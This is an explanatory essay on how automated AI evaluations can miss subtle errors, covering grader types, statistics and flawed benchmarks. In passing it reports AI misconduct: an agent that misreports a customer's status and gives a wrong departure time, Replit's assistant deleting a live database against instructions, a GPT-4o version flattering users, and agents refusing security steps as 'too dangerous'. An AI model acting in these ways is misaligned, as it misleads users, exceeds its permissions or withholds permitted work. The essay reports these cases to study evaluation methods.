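# The limits of automated AI evaluation: obvious failures and subtle errors

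## Parts of an automated evaluation and kinds of wrong answer

An automated evaluation is a test that gives an AI system a set of tasks and grades the results without a person judging each one. Developers use these tests to compare models and to check that a new version is not worse than the old one. The grading can be as simple as comparing two strings of text, or another AI model can do it. Because a machine does the grading, one evaluation can cover thousands of tasks, and an answer can count towards a published score without anyone having read it.

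One such answer came from a simulated airline help desk. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three AI models on τ-bench, a public test in which one model plays a customer-service agent, another plays the customer, and a database holds the bookings. A customer asked to fly from Atlanta to Philadelphia a day later than booked, in the cheapest economy seats. The agent, Kimi-K2-Thinking, booked the right flights on the right date and received full marks. But it had told the customer that one flight left at 5 PM, when the database listed 11 PM. A traveller who trusted that message would face a six-hour wait. An airline supervisor reading the conversation would not accept it as good service, but the test checked only whether the booking matched the expected one.

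### From a goal to a published claim

The vocabulary for describing such a case is not yet settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Some documents use "evaluation" to mean a single test, and others use it to mean a whole programme of testing. The definitions here follow, with small changes, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and NAAIMES's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union.

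A *task* is one problem with a defined input and a defined condition for success. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually want several because models vary from run to run. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including the messages, the calls the model makes to outside software, and what that software returns. The *outcome* is the state of affairs when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader* is whatever assigns the verdict or score. It may work from a *reference answer*, which the evaluation's creators consider correct, or from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

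With these terms it is possible to follow the flight change through the evaluation and find where the wrong departure time dropped out.

The designers of the test wanted to learn whether a model can deal with airline customers. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so they wrote tasks to stand in for it. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who have decided to automate the grading tend, at this stage, to favour whatever a machine can score. A machine can easily check whether a booking is correct, but it is much harder to check whether the customer came away correctly informed.

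This task consisted of a script for the simulated customer, a policy for the agent to follow, and a reference answer naming the flights, the cabin and the means of payment. Cao and colleagues ran every task four times, and the agent sent the 5 PM message in one of those trials. The transcript shows that the database returned a departure time of 23:00 and that the agent's message gave the wrong hour. The agent also made a second error by switching to a gift card without asking again after the system refused the travel certificate the customer had asked to use.

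The next part is the extracted answer, which is the part of the record that the grader compares. In a multiple-choice test this is a letter. Here it was the updated booking, and because the database held no record of the wrong hour, the error was excluded from the evaluation at this step. The verdict was a reward of 1.0. The average reward over 200 trials (fifty airline tasks, four attempts each) was 0.48. The published claim is that Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeds in 48% of airline trials, and a reader may well take this to mean that it serves customers properly 48% of the time. When Cao and colleagues counted a pass only if the agent had also kept to the policy, reported data accurately and met four similar conditions, the figure fell to 0.30.

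*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how readers infer an agent's capability from its score, and then infer from that capability that the agent will be useful in the real world and safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can fail. An agent may repair software by copying the fix from the project's history, so its score overstates its skill. A skilled agent may meet conditions in deployment that the test never included. An agent may also take a harmful step on the way to a correct final result.

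A failing verdict can also obscure the reason for the failure. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of computer-security challenges. In several low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A reader who saw only the score could not have told such a refusal from a lack of ability.

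### Three kinds of grader

Code is the cheapest kind of grader. It matches strings, runs tests on a program or, as on τ-bench, inspects a database. It applies the same rule every time, and anyone can read that rule. But the rule can be too rigid. Anthropic describes a test that marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991….

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the work, usually alongside a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

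ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the material that the evaluators supply with it, and ŷ is the verdict. A fact that appears in neither x nor C can affect the verdict only if the judge already learned it in training. Such a judge can grade an essay or a conversation, for which string matching is useless. It can also give different verdicts on the same work, and both Anthropic and NAAIMES advise evaluators to check it against human graders.

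People are the third kind of grader. Evaluators generally check code and LLM judges against expert judgement, because an expert can notice a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so human graders have an error rate too.

### Verdict against truth

A grader can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one, and work on simulated robots provides clear examples of both errors. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the code that checks whether a robot has carried out its instruction, across 142 tasks in three benchmarks.

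| | The work is acceptable | The work is not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Correct pass: the robot presses the bell, and the code records a success | False pass: the gripper stops above the bell without touching it, and the code records a success |
| **The grader fails it** | False fail: the stapler rests on the mat as instructed, but the code records a failure because it sits 5° off a required angle | Correct fail: the gripper never comes near the bell, and the code records a failure |

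Song and colleagues found 61 distinct defects, of which 40 produced false passes and 21 produced false fails. Code that left out part of the instruction usually passed unfinished work, while code that added a condition the instruction did not contain, such as the angle of the stapler, usually failed good work. One benchmark had 17 defects of the first kind and one of the second, while another had three of the first and nine of the second. Automated scores therefore do not always overstate a system's performance.

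The two errors can also offset each other in an average. For one robot model, repairing the code changed the verdict on 5.2% of attempts but moved the overall success rate by only 2.7 percentage points. Describing a grader therefore requires two figures: the share of acceptable work it passes (its sensitivity) and the share of unacceptable work it fails (its specificity).

False fails can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. It scored 95% after a researcher corrected the grading, dealt with other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in. Only part of that gain came from correcting the grading, and Kirgis and colleagues attribute an underestimate of 17% to overly strict answer ranges.

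The table's columns also depend on someone having decided what "acceptable" means. In a later version of τ-bench, the same model failed a booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic regards the result as a better solution for the user, which makes the verdict a false fail, but the airline might consider the solution unacceptable.

### Five kinds of subtle error

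A false pass is an obvious failure when a simple check or a quick reading would have exposed the fault, such as a crash, an empty reply or a wrong number. A subtle error is a fault in an answer that meets the stated checks, and only someone who examines the answer with knowledge of its subject or purpose will see it. Five kinds of subtle error recur.

A correct answer can come from invalid reasoning, and a grader that compares only final answers will pass it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a problem that asked for the sum m + n. A sound method and an unsound one gave different pairs of numbers (9 and 20, 7 and 22), but both pairs add up to 29. In another example, a model solved a wrong equation, obtained x = −827, and on the next line wrote the correct answer, x = 73. A grader that reads the steps can also pass flawed reasoning. In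 *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), one LLM judge noted that a solution's steps were in reverse order, justified the order, and gave full marks.

An agent can pass the automated check without doing the work as requested. In another τ-bench trial, a customer with a regular membership insisted that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a "Gold member". It passed because the task required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a milder form, in which agents with perfect scores did sums in their own text although their instructions required a calculator tool. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so the breach did no harm, but the rule exists because such sums can be wrong.

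True statements can mislead by omission. In a trial that also earned full marks, Kimi-K2-Thinking said that basic economy bookings cannot be modified but omitted that the policy allows a change of cabin. In a more serious example, a search for normal liver-test ranges produced masses of numbers that did not account for the patient's sex or ethnicity, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, a summary of a Guardian investigation from January 2026. Google disputes the Guardian's reporting and, according to Search Engine Journal, says that many of the examples were based on incomplete screenshots.

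A general rule can be wrong where an exception applies. The same investigation found that Google's summaries advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. This resembles ordinary dietary advice, but a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect" for these patients, who could become too unwell for treatment if they followed it. Legislation also contains many such exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the leading models scored 100% on 43 scenarios with straightforward eligibility rules, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the law placed exceptions inside exceptions. An evaluation that included only ordinary cases would miss this weakness.

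A reply with acceptable content can still cause harm through its tone. Suppose a chatbot correctly lists every weakness in a business plan but opens by calling the plan brilliant, which encourages the user to invest their savings in it. A rubric that covers only the weaknesses would give the reply full marks. Adding a criterion for tone may not help. Cao and colleagues had a judge score whether agents used professional and non-dismissive language, a criterion that flattery would meet as easily as courtesy, and all three models received a perfect 1.00.

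### How the boundary of "subtle" moves

Whether an error is subtle depends on the grader's knowledge and the time available for grading. The database check on τ-bench could not detect the 5 PM message. A person reading only the agent's messages to the customer would have had no reason to doubt it, but a person who also had the airline's records could have seen that the two times didn't match. A GPT-5 judge flagged the trial when Cao and colleagues gave it the policy, the reference answer and the whole transcript.

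Better methods also move the boundary. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) deals with research-level mathematics, where wrong solutions often look valid to LLM judges. Its alternative method favours reasoning that can be reconstructed and transferred, and it scored only 8–14% of wrong solutions above its average score for the question. You and colleagues survey judges that gather evidence before they decide, for example by rerunning code, querying a database or looking up current prescribing information. Such a judge can catch a wrong dosage if it finds the right page. So far, some of these judges have improved much less than others in the survey's comparison.

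A stricter grader also makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues read all 36 of Kimi-K2-Thinking's airline passes that the GPT-5 judge had flagged, and agreed with the judge on 34. In one of the other two, the agent had correctly refused a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Reading the flagged passes shows how often the judge's objections were right, but not how many violations it missed.

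## What automated scores establish: baselines, regressions and obvious failures

The airline test missed the 5 PM message because it compared only bookings. The comparison is still useful because an agent that books the wrong flight has certainly failed the customer. A correct booking is necessary for good service. Failing a check on a necessary condition shows that the work contains a fault, but passing rules out only that particular fault.

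Suppose that a grader never fails acceptable work. Every acceptable answer is then among those that pass, so the share of acceptable answers cannot exceed the pass rate. If a is the share of answers that are acceptable, and f is the share of unacceptable answers that the grader wrongly passes, the pass rate is

p = a + (1 − a)f,

which is never smaller than a. On this reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking's 48% in the airline trials means that it served customers properly at most 48% of the time. Adding further necessary conditions tightens the bound, as it did when Cao and colleagues' extra criteria brought the figure down to 30%. That lower figure is still a ceiling, and a slightly uncertain one, because their judge raised some false alarms.

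A score is not an upper bound on ability if the grader fails good work. Claude Opus 4.5's first score of 42% on CORE-Bench, for example, did not show the most it could do. A task that nobody could pass as written also makes the bound invalid. Reporting "at most 48%" therefore requires checking for false fails first.

Checks on necessary conditions are usually easy to write. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends using code wherever an objective rule can identify the failure. Such a rule might test whether a reply is in a format that other software can read, or whether an agent waited for a cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. Developers need to test each rule on examples that should pass and examples that should fail.

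### What a large number of trials settles

A machine can apply such a check thousands of times, and the gain in precision is easy to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. The standard error then measures how far the score would typically move if the evaluator drew a different set. For pass-or-fail grading with n independent tasks it is

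SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of an 80% pass rate on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If a person read twenty transcripts and found the same pass rate, the standard error would be 8.9 points, too large to tell a good agent from a mediocre one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so an evaluation with 500 tasks would need 2,000.

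The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 groups of text, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The airline score has the same problem because its 200 trials came from only fifty tasks. Its standard error is somewhere between 3.5 points, if all 200 trials are independent, and 7.1, if the four attempts at each task always agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. By that estimate, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3.0 and 4.5.

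Small gaps between models deserve particular suspicion because, as *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, points out, one model's score can vary between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Developers can measure the gap more precisely by giving both models the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. For example, if two versions of an agent both score around 80% on 500 tasks, comparing only their averages gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both versions find many of the same tasks hard, the task-by-task analysis reduces the margin to 3.5 points. A four-point drop would then be distinguishable from noise only in the task-by-task analysis.

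For rare failures, it is more useful to calculate how high the failure rate could be when a test finds none. If an agent fails with probability q, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A person reading those 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each would need 250 hours.

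This is strong evidence, but only about situations like those in the 3,000 trials. Repeating one booking 3,000 times would show only that the agent can handle that booking. The result also covers only failures that the check can detect. Even a failure rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

The same arithmetic applies to success. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and never solved 83 of them. Two modified versions of the agent then solved seven of the 83 at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The study does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because the original agent might have produced a similar number with another eight attempts at each task. A task that an agent has a 10% chance of solving on each run has a 43% chance of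 remaining unsolved after eight runs (0.9⁸).

### Capability suites and regression suites

A suite is a collection of tasks with a common purpose. Anthropic distinguishes capability suites, which measure what an agent can do, from regression suites, which check whether it can still do what it did before. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, because tasks the agent already completes leave no room to show improvement. A regression suite should have a pass rate close to 100%, so that any decline signals that something has broken. Once an agent has mastered a capability task, developers can move that task to the regression suite. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a separate suite for each purpose.

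The hamel.dev guide warns that a team passing 100% of its evaluations is probably not challenging its system enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. That makes sense for a capability suite, but a regression suite at 70% would be of little use because a newly broken task would be hard to pick out among the old failures.

A larger regression suite is more likely to catch a rare fault. Suppose a change breaks one situation in every hundred. A suite of 500 varied tasks has a 99% chance of including at least one broken situation, a suite of 100 has a 63% chance, and a suite of 50 has about a 39% chance. Anthropic still recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large, visible effects. More mature agents need larger suites to detect smaller effects.

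An agent can fail a regression task even if it hasn't got worse. If it passes each of 500 tasks 99% of the time, about five will fail on a typical run even when nobody has changed anything. Developers have to rerun those tasks before they conclude that the latest edit caused the failures.

### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Because results vary between runs, evaluators need to decide what several attempts at a task should add up to. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For an agent with a 75% chance of success on each of three independent trials,

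pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

With ten attempts, the first figure is almost 100% and the second is below 6%. Pass@k may be a reasonable measure for a programmer who can test ten proposed repairs and keep one that works. It is a poor guide for an airline, whose customers each get one attempt, and of little help where nobody can tell which of the ten attempts succeeded.

The average pass rate alone is not enough to calculate either measure for a whole suite. One agent might always pass three quarters of the tasks and always fail the rest, while another has a 75% chance of passing each task. Both average 75%, but the first has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 75%, whereas the second has the 98% and 42% above. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the difference matters in practice because a developer can keep the first agent away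 from the tasks it fails, which isn't possible when the tasks that fail change from run to run. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task to tell the two apart.

The same team put a number on this property. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency over T tasks as

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.25. An agent that failed everything would also score 1, so the figure makes sense only beside a pass rate. Consistency is one part of their wider measure of reliability, which also covers how well agents cope with altered conditions and whether their stated confidence matches their results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Two benchmarks are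 a narrow base, but the result is a reason not to infer consistency from a rising average.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, does not remove all the variation. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour under test. A model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at the normal setting will answer correctly every time at temperature zero, which makes it look more dependable than its users will find it.

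### An agent that does nothing

Before trusting a score, evaluators can test the evaluation itself with agents and solutions whose quality they already know. An agent that makes no attempt should score close to zero. One that answers four-option questions at random should score about 25%, and with 500 such questions a model needs roughly 29% to clearly beat guessing. If an idle or random agent scores higher than it should, the evaluation has false passes or tasks that are too easy to guess. A known-good solution should pass everything, so any failure is either a false fail or the result of a faulty task.

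τ-bench did badly on the first of these tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, had managed 35% on the airline set.

The idle agent earned its score on tasks that were designed to be impossible. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. Refusing and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged, and the grader checked only the database, so it could not distinguish a correct refusal from silence. Because the idle agent behaves identically every time, it scores 38% on both pass@k and pass^k for any k, and requiring success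 on every run would only have made it look better relative to agents whose results vary.

A second trivial agent did slightly better by printing the whole database in its reply, scoring 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. Some tasks required the answer to contain particular text, and the grader searched for that text without penalising the rest of the reply.

The airline test still has some value despite these results, because refusing an impossible request is part of the job and a database check will catch an agent that gives in. But unless later editions removed those tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking's 48% is only ten points above the score of an agent that never replied. Requiring the agent to look up the booking would stop an idle agent from passing, though the trial with the supposed Gold member shows that an agent can look up a record and then disregard it.

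Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, nine came without results for any trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test for general assistants, whose developers had reported how a plain search engine performed. A more recent benchmark, in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), asks agents to improve published machine-learning methods and includes human-verified reproductions of the original results. It also includes a baseline that only tunes the existing settings, and an agent that cannot beat that baseline has shown little scientific invention.

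A trivial baseline can also isolate one part of an agent's work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in a simulated physical environment and end each episode by reporting the result. The study kept the agents' actions fixed, replaced every report with "success", and scored the episodes again. This lowered the score for eight of ten models but raised it by 10.0 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 11.7 points for InternVL3.5-38B, because these two had often completed a task without reporting it correctly.

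If a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than an incapable agent. The company recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that the solution passes all the graders, which proves that the task is solvable.

### Automated tests and the alternatives

In January 2026 Anthropic compared automated evaluation with five other ways of learning how an agent performs.

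| Method | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | Fast, repeatable tests on every change, with no effect on users | Takes work to build and maintain; gives false confidence if the tasks don't match real use |
| Production monitoring | Real behaviour at scale, including problems nobody thought to test | Problems reach users first; signals are noisy and come without correct answers |
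| A/B testing, which gives different users different versions | Effects on real outcomes, such as whether users complete their tasks | Takes days or weeks; covers only versions already in use; gives little indication of causes |
| User feedback | Unexpected problems, with real examples | Sparse and self-selected; users rarely explain what went wrong |
| Reading transcripts | Subtle faults that automated checks miss | Slow; coverage and standards vary between reviewers |
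| Systematic human studies | Careful judgements from several trained raters | Expensive; raters disagree; specialised subjects need experts |

The comparison is based on the experience of the company and its customers, and includes no measurements of how many faults each method catches. The case for automation is still strong, and much of it follows from the arithmetic above.

Only an automated test lets a developer run the old and new versions on the same 500 situations at any time. In an A/B test, the two versions serve different people with different requests, so the developer loses the precision of a paired comparison. Repeatability also helps the developer find the cause of a fault. If every task passed after the previous edit and one now fails repeatedly, the developer has one edit to examine. Production monitoring might reveal the same fault a week later, after a dozen more changes.

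Testing without users matters most when a failure would do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues note that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a test environment, the same mistake would have led only to a failed trial and a reset. Developers can also stage rare or dangerous situations as often as they like, whereas a company that relies on monitoring has to wait for them to occur in real use.

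Deciding what to test takes most of the effort. The hamel.dev guide puts error analysis and evaluation at 60 to 80% of development time in its authors' own projects, with most of that time spent on understanding failures. An organisation with few experts may still get more from a ready-made benchmark than from any other method it has the resources to use. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. NAAIMES recommends them as a baseline or screening tool, with people also reviewing the work periodically.

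Developers can also automate checks for the errors those people find. Once someone has noticed the 5 PM message, a developer can add a check to the regression suite that compares the departure times in the agent's messages with the database. Running it on every later version makes any repeat of this subtle error an obvious failure.

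## How tasks and answer keys lose part of the original goal

A requirement affects the score only if someone has written it into the task, the reference answer or the tests. An airline evaluating its agents can't check for wrong departure times, for example, until someone has thought of including them. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released a version of GPT-4o in 2025 that flattered its users.

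An evaluator first turns a broad goal into a task, then writes a reference answer or a set of tests for it. As in the robot benchmarks, leaving out part of the goal at either step tends to produce false passes, and adding a condition the goal doesn't require tends to produce false fails.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test's scores support claims about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering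 word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

A GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model can get one wrong even when its reasoning is sound. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because nobody has shown how far skill at these problems carries over to other kinds of problems.

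The choice of questions can narrow the goal too. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

To see how benchmark designers deal with such gaps, the team searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords, AI screening and manual checks to narrow these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, which 29 specialists then reviewed. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured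 what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. An article that offers evidence of validity may still describe a poor test, so 53.4% is the share that offered any such evidence, whether strong or weak.

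### From a software repair to a test

SWE-bench shows both steps clearly because its designers built the tasks from existing records. They wanted to know whether a model could do the work of a software engineer. They collected bug reports and requests that the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair. It then writes its own repair, which must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

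The selection of tasks for SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task edition that became the industry standard, left out much of an engineer's work. Brand and Denain (2025) examined the tasks in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* About 87% were bug fixes, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. Annotators had estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. The designers kept only repairs that came with changes to the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Reviewers then removed vague reports, which made the grading fairer but excluded the work of interpreting vague requests.

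Contributors to a software project write tests to check the repair they have just made, and those tests can reject another good repair that differs in its details. OpenAI knew this in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained.

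For the new audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the repair. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other seven (5.1%) had other faults.

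One narrow test came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to produce diagrams that show the types declared in a program. The original repair happened to include a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name therefore fails before the tests check its solution. OpenAI's example of a wide test came from the mathematics library sympy. The original contributor fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

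The 59.4% covers only problems that a strong model had failed at least some of the time. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If the remaining 362 problems were all sound, the error rate for the benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10%. They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 invalid, and extrapolated. The estimates probably differ partly because the two groups used different standards to distinguish unfair tests from hard ones.

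The selection can also miss problems with the opposite fault, where the tests check too little. A model can pass such tests on all 64 runs with an incomplete repair, in which case the problem never enters the sample. So the audit provides good evidence of false fails but almost none of false passes.

If no legitimate repair could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest legitimate score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, but not all of their passes came from sound problems, since GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. Because the description left out this requirement, the task tested whether the model had seen the answer in training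 rather than how well it could program.

### SWE-Bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks built in a similar way. The pass rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

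An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied common failures, and after several passes a researcher made the final judgement. This group identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers assessed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249, or 34.1%. Since both groups reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

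OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories, with new names for what it had previously called narrow and wide tests.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the code that the prompt did not specify | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that the prompt omits and that a programmer could not reasonably infer | False fail |
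| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair passes | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail for a model that follows the prompt |

A misleading prompt can produce a false pass as well, if a model ignores its instructions and happens to do what the tests require.

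The agents and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests. The agents' route found them in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 30, and the engineers found them in 9.4%, or about 69. False fails are easier to find because they leave a reasonable repair and an error message as evidence. When a test checks too little, nothing looks wrong in the results, so the reviewer has to think of the missing check. Even the engineers' figure may be low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Maintainers who review repairs that have passed such tests reject many of them.

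The pass rate shows that models were getting credit on broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, the benchmark has only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some of those passes may have been good repairs that happened to match the tests, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

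### Wrong reference answers

Many knowledge tests have no code to run and grade each question against a single reference answer. If that answer is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses the mark, and one that makes the same mistake as the question's author gains it. A model that answered everything correctly would score 80% if 20% of the reference answers were wrong. If the errors in the key are spread evenly, two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 48% and 64%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

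On hard tests, errors in the answer key are more likely to remain because fewer people can spot them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and its developers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer can pass that filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The 29 percent figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents and compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature.

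In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, and several AI models attempted it eight times to show where their answers differed from the key. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 questions without changes. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and another group of experts settled on a final version. This added 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" category because the reviewers could not tell whether they were valid.

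By this count, only 27% of the exam was shown to be fit to use as published. The other 73% was not necessarily wrong, since some revised questions had ambiguous wording or a missing condition, and an uncertain question may be perfectly good. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain could be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

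When a program generates the reference answers, one error in it can make many of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case. One of them, RuleArena Tax, includes a form with the instruction to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the subtraction gives −$1,090. The program that produced the reference answers kept the negative number and calculated a refund of $387. A model that entered zero, as instructed, would report $703 owed and be marked wrong. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Running the program again would not have revealed the error, because it would have produced the same wrong numbers.

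A correct reference answer can also come from a faulty program. In another of the nine benchmarks, Xiao and Cai found a tax calculation that should have given one $2,000 exemption to Alice and another to her dependent father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and omitted Alice. The total was $4,000 either way, so comparing final answers did not reveal the error. The same program would give the wrong answer for a taxpayer with no dependants. The benchmark's developers had released it as training material for models.

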